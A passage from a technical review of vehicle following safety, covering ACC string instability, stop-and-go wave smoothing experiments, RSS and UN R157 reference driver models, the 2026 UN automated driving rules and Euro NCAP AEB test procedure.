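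Sensing delay uses up this allowance. If the car measures the gap and the lead vehicle's speed τ seconds late, but knows its own speed at once, the condition becomes:

k₁T² + 2k₂T ≥ 2 + 2τ(k₁T + k₂)

Half a second of delay raises the minimum headway in the example from 2.7 to 3.2 s. If the headway is less than or equal to the delay, no choice of gains can satisfy the condition.

A designer who wants to keep the 1.5 s headway can make the car respond more strongly to speed differences. Without any delay, raising k₂ from 0.07 to 0.5 is enough. With half a second of sensing delay, k₂ must be about 0.92. Actuator delay, the time between a braking command and the braking itself, limits how far k₂ can be raised. This delay hardly affects slow swings, but it makes a strong controller overcorrect quick ones. With k₂ at 0.6 and no sensing delay, the law tolerates an actuator delay of 0.5 s. If the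 actuator delay is 0.8 s, a swing that repeats every eight seconds grows by about 13% per car.

In cooperative ACC, cars communicate by radio to try to overcome the delays. *Experimental Implementation and Validation of Predictor-Based CACC for Vehicular Platoons* (2025) adds a predictor to compensate for actuator delay. In its road experiment, one car followed another from standstill to 3 m/s and through a series of speed changes, with essentially no overshoot. The result is encouraging, but the test involved only one following car at 11 km/h.

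Short headways remain attractive because they fit more cars on the road. If cars are 4.5 m long, travel at 25 m/s and keep a 2 m standstill gap in addition to the time headway, one lane carries about 2,860 vehicles an hour at a headway of 1 s and about 1,220 at 2.7 s. The higher figure holds only while nothing disturbs the flow. In simulations by Yao and Luo, strengthening the model's response to risk, which also brings the cars closer together, raised throughput from 925 to 1,244 vehicles an hour but also raised peak braking in an emergency from 4.1 to 5.3 m/s².

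### Production cars in a line

*Are commercially implemented adaptive cruise control systems string stable?* is still the clearest test of cars on sale. The researchers drove seven 2018 models from two manufacturers behind a lead car for more than 1,200 miles in total. In some runs, the lead car alternated between 55 and 49 mph, holding each speed for at least 30 seconds. In others, it slowed by 6 to 20 mph for five seconds. The researchers fitted the ACC law, with a sensing delay, to each car at its shortest and longest following settings, and all 14 fits were string unstable.

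They then drove seven identical cars in a line behind a computer-controlled lead vehicle at 50 mph (22.4 m/s), with ACC on its shortest setting. The lead vehicle slowed quickly to 44 mph. Each follower braked harder than the one ahead, and the 6 mph drop in speed grew by an average of about 23% per car, to a 25 mph drop at the last car. The fitted model had predicted a drop of only 21 mph.

For the car in the line test, the fits give a worst-case growth of about 28% per car on the shortest following setting, for swings with a period of 35 seconds, and about 16% on the longest, for swings with a period of nearly 80 seconds. Other car models differed a good deal. In simulated lines on the shortest setting, one mid-size SUV's ACC dropped out in any line longer than four vehicles, while a hybrid hatchback's kept working in lines of up to 15. One compact SUV was almost equally unstable on both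 settings.

At the shortest setting, two of the seven cars have a fitted delay longer than their fitted headway, so better gains alone could not have made them stable. The true delays may be longer, because the fitting procedure capped the delay at 1 s and three of the 14 values lie within 0.01 s of that cap.

*Understanding Collective Stability of ACC Systems* also reports that short headway settings were unstable while longer ones promoted stability. Its data came from OpenACC, a campaign of car-following experiments run by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. This result is more favourable to long settings than the American one, in which even headways of about 2 s were unstable. The cars were different, and amplification of a few per cent per car is easy to miss in a short line.

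None of this proves that ACC makes traffic worse than human drivers do. *Fundamental Diagrams of Commercial Adaptive Cruise Control* (2021) cites response times of 0.6 to 3.7 s from the OpenACC campaign, comparable to those of human drivers. The researchers who ran the American tests did not compare ACC with human drivers, and they say that ACC could still do better. Gunter and colleagues also found that a moderately long line of string-unstable cars can damp some disturbances, because cars that amplify disturbances at one frequency don't necessarily amplify them at every frequency. The American cars are now eight years old, and newer software may behave differently.

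By 2024, the Joint Research Centre was using ACC as a reliable way to disturb traffic. *Learning to Car-Follow Using an Inertia-Oriented Driving Technique* (Mattas, Lucas-Alba and colleagues, 2025) describes a driver-training experiment with lines of six cars, in which the first car varied its speed between 30 and 45 km/h. The researchers put an ACC car second to make the stop-and-go worse for the four drivers behind it.

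### Harder braking with less time

Amplification matters for safety because the drivers who have to brake hardest are the furthest from the cause. In the table above, the lead driver slows at a barely noticeable 0.4 m/s², while the tenth follower brakes at 2.5 m/s². The later cars also lose more of their gap. If each car copies the speed of the one ahead a second late, the first follower loses 2 m and the tenth loses about 10 m, half of the 20 m gap it starts with at 20 m/s and a 1 s headway.

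Driver assistance can return control to the driver when a slowdown is most severe. In the eight-car test, the last car slowed the most, and its ACC returned control to the driver when the car fell below the system's minimum speed of 25 mph. The driver had been supervising a car that followed smoothly, and now had to take over the pedals at the lowest point of the slowdown. AEB might still prevent a crash in such a case.

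Mattas and colleagues call the same danger an accordion effect, in which the line of cars stretches and then closes up with sudden braking that can lead to rear-end collisions. A car that smooths its speed protects the people behind it and saves fuel.

### One controlled car on a ring

A driver can stop a wave by not copying the speed changes of the car ahead. Stern, Cui and colleagues (2017) tested this in *Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles*, using 21 or 22 cars on a 260 m circular track. Every car had a human driver, but a computer could take over the speed of one car. Once a wave had formed, this car began to drive at a steady speed close to the traffic's average, so the gap in front of it grew when the car ahead accelerated and shrank when the car ahead slowed.

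In run A, software called FollowerStopper held a speed chosen by an observer and slowed only when the gap became too short. In run B, a trained human driver did the same using a speedometer. In run C, software set the target speed to the car's average over the previous 38 seconds, about one lap.

| Run | Spread of speeds | Fuel use | Hard braking | Throughput |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: software, speed set by observer | −81% | −43% | −99% | +14% |
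| B: trained human driver | −50% | −22% | −76% | +10% |
| C: software, speed set by itself | −55% | −28% | −74% | −2.5% |

These figures compare the first interval with a wave to the best interval under control, so they show what is possible rather than typical. In run A, the best target speed was 7.5 m/s. At 6.5 m/s, throughput fell slightly below its uncontrolled level, and at 8 m/s the wave returned because the car's target speed was higher than the speed of the traffic.

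The throughput gain is the least certain result. The highest throughput in run A, 2,133 vehicles an hour, came after Stern and colleagues had switched the controller off, so some of the increase may reflect drivers getting used to the track. The researchers also told drivers to emphasise catching up whenever a gap opened, which made waves more likely. They did this so that nobody would smooth the traffic by accident, but it probably made the uncontrolled traffic rougher than usual.

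Run B shows that damping a wave doesn't require automation. Mattas and colleagues trained 12 drivers for about an hour to hold a steady speed behind an erratic leader. In the simulator, the spread of their speeds fell from 7.6 to 3.2 m/s with no significant change in average speed. They also varied their speed less on the test circuit. But all the drivers were trained, so there was no untrained group to show how much of the improvement came from practice.

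### A hundred cars in Nashville

A ring has only one lane, and cars cannot leave it. To test the idea in real traffic, a group of universities called CIRCLES put 100 cars with modified cruise control on Interstate 24 near Nashville. Vanderbilt University's *AI-powered cruise control system may pave the way to fuel efficiency* dates the experiment to 14–18 November 2022 and describes the fleet as Nissan Rogues, though at least one car was a Toyota.

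According to *Traffic Control via Connected and Automated Vehicles (CAVs)*, a central speed planner combined live traffic data with reports from the cars and sent each car a target speed over the mobile network. Software in each car overrode the standard adaptive cruise control and used the car's sensors to decide how closely it could match that speed. The system was a form of driver assistance, and every car had a human driver.

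The most detailed measurement comes from the Toyota, a RAV4. Hayat, Alanqary and colleagues (2023), in *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers*, programmed it to calculate three accelerations and use the lowest. One kept the car slow enough to stop if the lead vehicle braked as hard as possible, another brought it towards the target speed, and the third was based on a prediction of what the lead vehicle would do. Roadside cameras tracked every nearby vehicle as the car met a wave in the third of four lanes.

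The variance of speed was 52% lower among the cars up to 400 m behind the RAV4 (9.4 m²/s²) than among the cars ahead of it (19.6 m²/s²). In a lane without a controlled car, the wave passed through without weakening. The RAV4 eventually caught up with the slow traffic and had to slow down too.

The effect faded with distance. Variance was 52% lower over the first 600 m behind the car than in the traffic up to 1,400 m ahead of it, 22% lower over the first 1,000 m and 5% higher over the first 1,400 m. The paper's introduction gives a 50% reduction over the same 1,400 m behind the car, which contradicts its own table.

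Hayat and colleagues consider the motorway result similar to the one on the ring, but the ring figures are standard deviations and the motorway figure is a variance, which is the square of a standard deviation. Converted to variance, the reduction on the ring was 96% in run A and about 75% even with the human driver in run B. The motorway reduction is much smaller and comes from a single wave. It also compares cars ahead with cars behind rather than the same traffic with and without control, so some of the difference could have arisen without control.

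Vanderbilt University's *CIRCLES* claims more broadly that the experiment demonstrated wave smoothing with about 5% of the traffic automated, but evidence from one car and one wave can't establish that. Hayat and colleagues expected the controlled cars to make up only 1 to 3% of the traffic, and at those shares the smoothed stretches behind them may not connect.

Simulations prepared for the test give larger numbers. In *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening*, Jang, Lichtlé and colleagues (2024) replayed recorded traffic with 4% of the vehicles under automated control. In congestion, the controller the team deployed cut fuel use by 17% or 23%, depending on which of two speed planners guided it, and raised throughput by 2 to 3%. In free-flowing traffic, it saved no fuel. Three other versions saved 25% or more there, but they lowered average speed by more than a fifth. When training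 one controller, the team had to penalise large gaps to keep it from learning to save fuel by stopping.

*Emission reduction potential of freeway stop-and-go wave smoothing* (2026) uses more than 500,000 vehicle trajectories, generated from nine weeks of morning traffic on the same motorway in 2024. It estimates that smoothing the waves could cut carbon dioxide emissions from passenger cars by roughly 10 to 14%. This is far below the best fuel saving on the ring, but it is probably a better guide to ordinary roads.

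Large gaps are also a problem on a road with several lanes, because other drivers move into them. A close cut-in could switch off the RAV4's controller. *Virtual Rings on Highways* (2022) suggests that controlled cars should respond to the traffic behind them as well as ahead of them, partly because the drivers behind would then have less reason to overtake.

### Crawling, standstill and restart

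Many of these systems do not work at the low speeds found in the worst part of a jam. Four of the seven 2018 cars in the American tests had ACC that operated only above 25 mph, while the other three could follow to a complete stop. The RAV4's controller engaged only above 20 mph. When the researchers expected a long spell below that speed, a passenger read out the computer's commands and the driver carried them out manually.

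Restarting spreads backwards along the line, as braking does. If each driver sets off 1.5 s after the one ahead, the fortieth driver waits about a minute. Where ACC needs a button press to restart, a driver who takes an extra 2 s to notice that the car ahead has moved delays everyone behind by 2 s.

Losing track of the lead vehicle also causes trouble in slow traffic. Hills, curves and the radar's limits interrupted the RAV4's signal several times. Its software originally assumed that the lead vehicle was still at the last measured gap and speed. If that speed was low, the car could keep driving too slowly, fall further back and never get close enough to detect the lead vehicle again. Hayat and colleagues solved this by gradually increasing the assumed gap, which let the car speed up until the radar detected something. This worked with an attentive driver and a researcher on board, but the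 car accelerates towards a vehicle it can't detect, so an ADS would need a safer solution.

### Level 3 in traffic jams and UN Regulation 157

Carmakers first offered Level 3 driving to the public for use in traffic jams, where speeds are low, all traffic moves in the same direction, and drivers would gladly do something else. Honda leased 100 Legend saloons with its Traffic Jam Pilot in Japan from 2021. Mercedes-Benz launched Drive Pilot in Germany in 2022 for speeds up to 60 km/h and raised the limit to 95 km/h in 2025. BMW followed in 2024 with Personal Pilot L3, also limited to 60 km/h. These systems have been niche options on expensive cars, and their availability has varied by model and country.

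UN Regulation 157, the international rule for automated lane keeping systems, originally allowed them only up to 60 km/h. Governments began discussing string stability when they considered allowing motorway speeds, at which a Level 3 car would follow other vehicles in flowing traffic and could start a wave of braking as well as get caught in one.

GRVA's *UN R157* (2021), a document from the UN working party on automated vehicles, records a September 2021 progress report by the British expert on a special interest group that was drafting provisions for higher speeds. The group's items included "smooth and anticipatory driving that avoids inducing string instability in traffic", following distances, detection range and a new reference model of performance. The working party also had a proposal to raise the maximum speed to 130 km/h but did not decide on it at that session. Governments adopted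 the higher limit in 2022.

The phrase in the 2021 record describes a kind of driving but sets no limit that a test could apply. The natural limit would be an amplification no greater than one, which can be measured with two cars. The lead vehicle would have to vary its speed slowly, because the 2018 cars amplified speed swings most when the swings lasted from half a minute to more than a minute. A single sharp braking test could miss this amplification.

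## Safe distance and the reference driver

Some collisions with a braking car ahead are unavoidable for any driver, so testers need a way to decide which ones the vehicle under test should have avoided. One method is to calculate the gap from which a follower can always stop in time, and hold the follower responsible if it kept a smaller gap. Another is to simulate a competent driver, called the reference driver, in the same situation. If the reference driver stops in time, the collision counts as preventable and the vehicle under test must avoid it too. Otherwise, the vehicle only has to reduce the damage.

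### A gap from which the follower can always stop

The best-known rule for the gap between vehicles is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) proposed it in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* while at Mobileye, which makes driver assistance and automated driving technology. They wanted a rule that engineers could prove, because test driving can't supply the evidence. They estimated that showing a system causes no more than one death per billion hours would take about 30 billion miles of driving, and that any change to its planning software would mean driving those miles again.

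RSS starts from much the same worst case as Gipps' model, a lead vehicle that suddenly brakes to a stop, but assumes that the follower may even speed up before it responds. The distances are:

- During the response time ρ, the follower accelerates at a and covers vρ + ½aρ². Its speed rises to v + aρ.
- It then brakes at b and covers (v + aρ)² / (2b) before it stops.
- The lead vehicle brakes at B and covers u² / (2B) before it stops.

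The gap has to make up the difference:

Minimum distance = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / (2b) − u² / (2B)

If the result is negative, the minimum distance is zero. In the running example, the follower drives at 30 m/s and the lead vehicle at 20 m/s. With a response time of 1 s, acceleration of 2 m/s², follower braking of 4 m/s² and lead braking of 8 m/s², the minimum distance is 30 + 1 + 128 − 25 = 134 m, compared with an actual gap of 50 m.

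The formula uses only the positions where the two vehicles stop, which is enough as long as the follower brakes no harder than the lead vehicle. In that case, the lead vehicle is never faster than the follower after their speeds become equal, so the gap can't grow again and is smallest when both have stopped. If the follower brakes harder, the vehicles can be closest while both are still moving. In the example, if the follower brakes at 8 m/s² without delay and the lead vehicle brakes at 4 m/s², the formula gives 6 m, but the follower needs 12.5 m.

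RSS also defines what the follower must do when the gap is too short. During the response time it may accelerate at no more than a, and after that it must brake at b or harder until the gap is safe again. If it has stopped, it must remain stopped. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that a follower that starts with a safe gap and obeys these rules never hits the vehicle ahead, provided that vehicle doesn't reverse or brake harder than B. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) repeats the proof for travel along the lane in KeYmaera X, a program that checks proofs about moving systems.

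The proof doesn't cover the running example, because the car is already 84 m too close. If the car caught up with the lead vehicle at a steady closing speed of 10 m/s, it broke the rule more than eight seconds ago. If another driver has just cut in 50 m ahead, that driver may be responsible instead under RSS. Cautious constants explain only part of the shortfall. If the lead vehicle brakes at 8 m/s², it stops after 25 m, so the follower has 75 m in which to stop. The follower travels 30 m during a one-second delay, and stopping from 30 m/s in the remaining 45 m requires braking at 10 m/s², about the limit of tyres on a dry road.

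### How much the assumptions matter

The table shows the minimum distance for different values of the constants, for the running example and for steady following with both cars at 30 m/s.

| Assumptions | Lead at 20 m/s | Lead at 30 m/s | Headway in steady following |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 134 m | 103 m | 3.4 s |
| Response time 0.5 s | 110 m | 79 m | 2.6 s |
| No acceleration during the response | 118 m | 86 m | 2.9 s |
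| Own braking 6 m/s² | 91 m | 60 m | 2.0 s |
| Own braking 8 m/s² | 70 m | 39 m | 1.3 s |
| Lead braking 6 m/s² | 126 m | 84 m | 2.8 s |
| Lead braking without limit | 159 m | 159 m | 5.3 s |
| Response 0.5 s, no acceleration, own braking 8 m/s² | 46 m | 15 m | 0.5 s |

Designers can therefore use the same formula to justify a headway of 3.4 s or 0.5 s at motorway speed. Of the plausible changes, a change in the car's own assumed braking has the largest effect, because halving it doubles the largest term. A car designed to brake at 8 m/s² fits into normal traffic but has almost no reserve on a wet road, while other drivers will keep cutting in front of one designed for 4 m/s².

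Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues describe the constants as a trade-off between soundness and usefulness. If the model assumed that the lead vehicle could stop instantly, a following car would have to treat every car ahead as stationary, and normal traffic would be impossible. They want regulators to choose the values, with separate ones for human and automated drivers and for wet or icy roads. That seems right, but it means the proof alone can't establish whether a particular gap is safe enough. The proof shows that the gap is sufficient if the assumptions hold, and regulators still have to decide how often those assumptions may fail.

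### What UN Regulation 157 requires behind another vehicle

Regulators have set some of these values for Level 3 systems. United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), in the version that took effect in January 2023, fixes a minimum time gap for each speed up to 60 km/h. (A German-language paper from the Council of the EU lists the regulation among those up for amendment in June 2026, so some details may have changed.)

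| Speed | Cars and vans: time | Cars and vans: distance | Buses and lorries: time | Buses and lorries: distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.2 km/h | 1.0 s | 2.0 m | 1.2 s | 2.4 m |
| 10 km/h | 1.1 s | 3.1 m | 1.4 s | 3.9 m |
| 20 km/h | 1.2 s | 6.7 m | 1.6 s | 8.9 m |
| 30 km/h | 1.3 s | 10.8 m | 1.8 s | 15.0 m |
| 40 km/h | 1.4 s | 15.6 m | 2.0 s | 22.2 m |
| 50 km/h | 1.5 s | 20.8 m | 2.2 s | 30.6 m |
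| 60 km/h | 1.6 s | 26.7 m | 2.4 s | 40.0 m |

If both vehicles brake equally hard from the same speed, the follower can start braking up to one headway after the lead vehicle without hitting it. At 60 km/h, a gap of 26.7 m gives the follower 1.6 s. If the lead vehicle brakes at 9 m/s² and the follower at only 7 m/s², this drops to about 1.3 s. Software with good sensors can comfortably react in that time. RSS with the constants of the running example would require a gap of 44 m at this speed, mostly because it assumes weak braking by the follower.

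The table stops at 60 km/h, although the regulation now allows these systems up to 130 km/h if they can change lanes by themselves when the driver doesn't take over. Above 60 km/h, the system must keep the minimum distance set by national traffic law, so the legal minimum depends on the country. Extending the table's pattern to the running example's 108 km/h would give about 2.1 s, or 62 m, but the regulation doesn't extend it. When something disturbs the gap, the system must restore it without harsh braking and with some strategy against string instability.

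Two other requirements matter more for safety than the table. The system must be able to stop behind a stationary vehicle from any speed at which it operates. This is much stricter than the design of the Mach-E's ACC, which ignores stationary vehicles when the car is travelling above 65 mph. The system must also avoid hitting a lead vehicle that brakes as hard as it can, unless that vehicle has just cut in and left less than the minimum gap.

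Beyond these cases, the system must not cause collisions that are "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". An annex describes two driver models that testers can use as guidance on which collisions are preventable. The models cover cut-ins, cut-outs and sudden braking by a lead vehicle. According to the annex, an automated system may well avoid some collisions that count as unpreventable under the models.

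### The competent and careful driver

The annex calls its older model "Performance model 1". It represents an attentive driver who avoids a collision only by braking, and who brakes either fully or not at all. When the lead vehicle brakes, the sequence is:

- At 0 s, the lead vehicle's deceleration passes 5 m/s².
- At 0.4 s, the driver has recognised the risk.
- At 1.15 s, after a further delay of 0.75 s, braking begins.
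- At 1.75 s, braking reaches its maximum of 0.774 g, or 7.6 m/s².

The gradual build-up of braking adds about as much stopping distance as another 0.3 s of delay. The driver needs 42 m to stop from 60 km/h. A lead vehicle that brakes at 1 g from the same speed stops in 14 m, so the driver needs a gap of 28 m, or a headway of 1.7 s. The same calculation gives 1.9 s at 108 km/h and just under 2.0 s at 130 km/h. This agrees with the annex, in which a driver with a headway of 2.0 s avoids hitting a lead vehicle that brakes at up to 1 g.

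But 28 m is slightly more than the 26.7 m minimum that the regulation sets at 60 km/h. At that minimum, the simulated driver would hit a lead vehicle that brakes at 1 g, and the model would class the collision as unpreventable. The separate rule about full braking still requires the automated system to avoid it, so the regulation is a little stricter than its reference driver, at least in this case.

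The 5 m/s² threshold is harder to defend. A lead vehicle braking at 4 m/s² never crosses it, even if it brakes to a stop, and neither does one moving at a steady 20 m/s, as in the running example. The annex lists following distance as another factor that affects when the driver perceives a risk, but gives no formula for it in this scenario. The model is meant for sudden emergencies and is of little use for the approach that precedes them.

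### The Fuzzy Safety Model

The Joint Research Centre (JRC) developed the Fuzzy Safety Model (FSM), which the annex calls "Performance model 2", to represent a driver who anticipates trouble. In fuzzy logic, a condition such as "the gap is unsafe" can be partly true, with a value between 0 and 1. The simulated driver brakes harder as that value rises, so a slightly short gap leads only to gentle braking.

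The model calculates two scores. The proactive score covers the possibility that the lead vehicle will brake to a stop, and compares the gap, less 2 m, with two distances:

- Safe distance = 0.75v + v²/(2 × 4) − u²/(2 × 7) + 2
- Unsafe distance = 0.75v + v²/(2 × 6) − u²/(2 × 7)

Apart from the extra 2 m, both distances follow the RSS formula with no acceleration, a response time of 0.75 s and lead braking of 7 m/s². The safe distance assumes that the follower brakes at a comfortable 4 m/s², and the unsafe distance assumes its maximum of 6 m/s². The score is 0 above the safe distance and 1 below the unsafe distance, and changes linearly between them.

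The critical score asks a less pessimistic question, namely whether the follower can still match the lead vehicle's present speed. The model lets the follower carry on with its current acceleration for 0.75 s and then calculates the distance it needs at 4 m/s² and at 6 m/s². Again the score is 0 above the longer distance and 1 below the shorter one. The two scores determine the braking:

- If the critical score is 0, braking = 4 × proactive score.
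- If the critical score is above 0, braking = 4 + 2 × critical score.

The braking takes effect 0.75 s later and builds up at no more than 12.65 m/s³, the same rate as in the older model.

In the running example, the safe distance is 108 m and the unsafe distance is 69 m. The gap minus 2 m is 48 m, which is below the unsafe distance, so the proactive score is 1. The follower needs 20 m to brake comfortably and has 50 m, so the critical score is 0. The FSM's simulated driver therefore brakes at 4 m/s², which is more cautious than the required 1 m/s² but much gentler than the 11 m/s² given by the IDM.

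With both cars at 108 km/h, the model begins to brake lightly when the headway falls below about 2.5 s, even if the lead vehicle holds its speed. At 60 km/h and the legal minimum distance of 26.7 m, it brakes at 1.4 m/s², so a driver who behaved like the model would not stay at the distance that the same regulation allows.

The two models also handle an emergency differently. Suppose both vehicles travel at 60 km/h with a headway of 2 s (a gap of 33 m), and the lead vehicle suddenly brakes to a stop at 6 m/s².

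| | Competent and careful driver | Fuzzy Safety Model |
|---|---|---|
| Braking begins | 1.15 s | 0.9 s |
| Braking after 1.8 s | 7.6 m/s² | 4 m/s² |
| Hardest braking | 7.6 m/s² | about 5 m/s² |
| Gap at the end | 14 m | less than 1 m |

Both drivers avoid the collision, so both models class it as preventable. The FSM starts braking earlier but ends up much closer to the lead vehicle, because it brakes gently at first and harder only when comfortable braking is no longer enough. Braking early helps mainly when the danger develops gradually. The assumption that the lead vehicle brakes at no more than 7 m/s² is also optimistic for a dry road.

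In the stopped-vehicle version of the running example, neither driver could avoid a collision if the stopped car came into view only 50 m ahead, as it might in a cut-out. With a 1.15 s delay starting at that moment, the competent and careful driver would hit it at about 28 m/s. The FSM driver, with a 0.75 s delay, would hit it at about 26 m/s. Both could have stopped in time if the car had been visible from 200 m. A test therefore has to specify when the reference driver first sees the hazard, and that choice can matter more than the choice of model.

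### The models against human drivers

The JRC argued for its own model, the FSM, in *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles* (2022), which compares it with RSS and the two models then in the regulation. RSS, as the researchers applied it, and the two regulation models brake either fully or not at all. The researchers object that careful drivers slow down early to avoid emergencies. In their simulations, this anticipation greatly reduced the number of unpreventable scenarios. The FSM also did best when they checked all four models' classifications against recorded traffic, so it went into the proposal to amend the regulation.

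The team that built the FSM also ran this comparison, using recordings of ordinary motorway driving. A model of emergency behaviour can perform well on such data without being tested in an emergency. *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval* (Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman, 2024) therefore tested both of the regulation's current models on near-crashes. Olleja and Bärgman work at Chalmers University of Technology in Gothenburg, and Markkula works at the University of Leeds.

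The researchers took their cases from SHRP2, an American study that recorded the everyday driving of more than 3,000 volunteers over two years. All 38 cases were cut-ins, in which a slower car moved abruptly into the lane and the driver behind had to brake. The researchers reconstructed the other car's path from video, removed the real driver's braking and held the speed constant from that point. They then simulated each model driving in the real driver's place. If the driver behind had not reacted, 24 of the 38 cases would have ended in a crash.

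The competent and careful driver model responded in 34 of the 38 cases and braked later than the real driver in 27 of them. The median delay was 0.5 s, and the model crashed three times. The FSM responded in all 38 cases and never crashed. It braked earlier than the real driver in 28 cases, with a median lead of 0.7 s, and in five cases it was more than 2 s early. It once braked for a car still two lanes away.

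Olleja and colleagues conclude that the competent and careful driver model isn't competent enough and that the FSM is probably too careful. The timing results support this better than the crash count does, because the researchers chose near-crashes, in which the human drivers had avoided every collision. The drivers were also young, with 66% under 35. The researchers think they were average or somewhat worse than average at driving, which would make the competent and careful model's late braking look even worse.

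Only part of this applies to following a vehicle that is already in the lane. The competent and careful driver was late partly because it does not respond until the other car has moved 0.375 m from the centre of its lane, and the FSM was early partly because it responds to small sideways movements. Neither matters when the lead vehicle brakes straight ahead. However, the competent and careful driver still takes the same 1.15 s to respond whether the danger is mild or extreme, whereas research on rear-end crashes, which Olleja and colleagues cite, shows that urgency affects how fast people respond. The FSM also still tends to brake lightly at long headways, as the calculation at 108 km/h shows. The obvious next step would be a test on near-crashes with a braking lead vehicle, and SHRP2 might well supply the cases.

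### Typical, careful or ideal

These results reflect a dispute about what a reference driver should represent. A model of typical drivers would be the easiest to check, because recordings show what typical drivers do. But many people follow with a headway of less than 1 s, and with either of the regulation's delays, even a driver with a headway of 1 s can't avoid hitting a lead vehicle that brakes at 1 g. A tester who used such a driver as the reference would have to class common rear-end crashes as unpreventable, although a longer gap would have prevented them.

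The regulation uses a careful driver as its reference, defining unreasonable risk as risk higher than that of "a competently and carefully driven manual vehicle". *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (2025) observes that this definition does not specify how to measure the risk, and that one could compare accident statistics, rule violations or even effects on traffic flow. Nobody has a sample of drivers certified as careful, so modellers have to decide for themselves which behaviour counts as careful.

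Olleja and colleagues want the benchmark to perform like a careful human driver. If it crashed where a careful driver wouldn't, a dangerous system could pass the test. It also shouldn't brake much earlier than a careful driver would. They give the example of a car that drifts slightly within its own lane, then swerves across a second or two later. A model that brakes at the drift avoids the crash, so the test counts the crash as preventable, although a careful human might have ignored the drift and been unable to stop.

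The JRC, by contrast, argues for anticipation. Its researchers present the FSM as a way to set higher standards for the first automated vehicles. If a machine can detect the drift and ease off with little disruption, it is hard to see why human inattention to the drift should excuse the machine from responding. The counterargument is that early braking annoys the occupants, disturbs the traffic behind and can cause rear-end collisions, so a benchmark that rewards it may shift risk from one driver to another.

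RSS comes closest to an ideal driver. It is based on reasonable assumptions about other road users rather than on how people behave, and it provably prevents collisions if everyone follows the rules. The JRC objects that it leaves out defensive driving. Supporters could answer that RSS only sets the limit, and that designers can still make a car brake gently well before reaching it.

For car following, the choice of reference driver may matter less than the gap the driver starts with. A reference driver who takes over when the lead vehicle brakes starts with the gap the automated system chose. The closer the system follows, the more crashes the reference driver cannot prevent, so a reckless system could do well in the test. Regulation 157 prevents this up to 60 km/h with a table of following distances. Above that speed, it relies on national law and on the requirement to avoid hitting a lead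 vehicle that brakes at full force. A test without such rules should give the reference driver a gap that does not depend on the system's.

The FSM may be useful for selecting tests as well as for deciding pass or fail. Vass, Mattas and colleagues (2026), a group that includes JRC researchers, used it in a track campaign to grade preventable cut-ins by difficulty. Such grading would let testers choose a few demanding cases instead of many easy ones, and it depends less than a pass-or-fail decision on exactly where the line between preventable and unpreventable falls.

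### The UN rules of June 2026

On June 24, 2026, the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations approved the first global rules for fully automated driving, as UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports. One version, a UN Regulation to be numbered 185, is for countries where an authority approves each vehicle type before sale. The other, a Global Technical Regulation, is for countries under a different agreement, including the United States. Each of these countries is expected to start its own process for adopting some or all of the text, according to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026).

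The UN Regulation is not yet in force. In a notice dated 30 July 2026, the United Nations (2026) gave the participating countries six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation counts as adopted and takes effect when that period ends in late January 2027.

The new rules still require an ADS to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, but they change how the comparison is made. According to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a law firm's summary of the draft, the ADS must also avoid collisions with safety-relevant objects and obey traffic law. The manufacturer has to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence from simulation, track tests and public roads, and authorities audit whether its scenarios cover what is reasonably foreseeable. Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting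 group, told the forum that the drafts depend more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria, according to session reports in *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) on GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulations.

Separate guidance covers how a manufacturer should apply the human standard. A proposal summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* describes the competent and careful driver as a general concept and a technology-neutral basis for comparison. Manufacturers would explain how they define it and allow for national differences. They could use a reference driver, a behaviour-based approach, or a combination of approaches, and none would be presumed better. Drafters planned to bring a revised version of the full guidance to the UN working party in September 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs'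 *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

This flexibility makes sense for a rule that has to cover both robotaxis in cities and lorries on motorways, because there is no agreed reference driver for most situations they will meet. The drawback for car following is that, under the proposed guidance, one manufacturer could defend its gap with the FSM and another with RSS and its own constants. Both could claim to match a careful driver while keeping very different distances at the same speed. The approval authority would then have to judge the assumptions about response time and braking, which Regulation 157 had written down. Some countries may fix more of the details themselves. In January 2026, China's representative told the working party that the country's national regulation builds on the global draft and adds more detailed provisions.

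## Track tests with a stopped, slower or braking target

Most track tests compare the vehicle under test with other cars or with a fixed limit, not with a reference driver. A laboratory sends the vehicle towards a soft dummy car and records its speed if it hits the dummy. The result doesn't show whether a careful human would have stopped.

The best-known consumer programmes are Euro NCAP (the European New Car Assessment Programme), which gives cars up to five stars; the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund; and NHTSA's New Car Assessment Program (US NCAP). Two sets of legal rules, the American AEB standard (FMVSS 127) and UN Regulation 157, also involve track tests.

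### One run from start to finish

Euro NCAP's *Crash Avoidance Frontal Collisions Protocol* (2026) describes the procedure in the most detail. In one run, for example, the car approaches a stationary target at 60 km/h and brakes by itself. The target is a full-size soft car, built to an international standard, on a low platform that can drive itself along the track for tests with a moving target.

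The test car is new. If the manufacturer asks, the laboratory drives it up to 100 km in ordinary traffic so that the sensors can calibrate themselves. If it skips this drive, it beds in the brakes with twenty moderate stops from 56 km/h and three hard ones from 72 km/h. The car carries 200 kg, including the driver and the instruments, and its AEB is on the middle setting. The track must be dry and almost level, with good grip. The tests also require daylight of more than 2,000 lux, an air temperature between 5 and 40 °C, wind below 10 m/s, and no bridges, gantries or signs above the car's path.

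Robots usually operate the steering and the accelerator. The run begins at a TTC of 4 seconds, which at 60 km/h is 67 m from the target. From then until the car first warns or brakes, its speed must stay between 60 and 61 km/h and its path within 5 cm of the intended line. If the steering wheel turns faster than 15 degrees a second, the run doesn't count.

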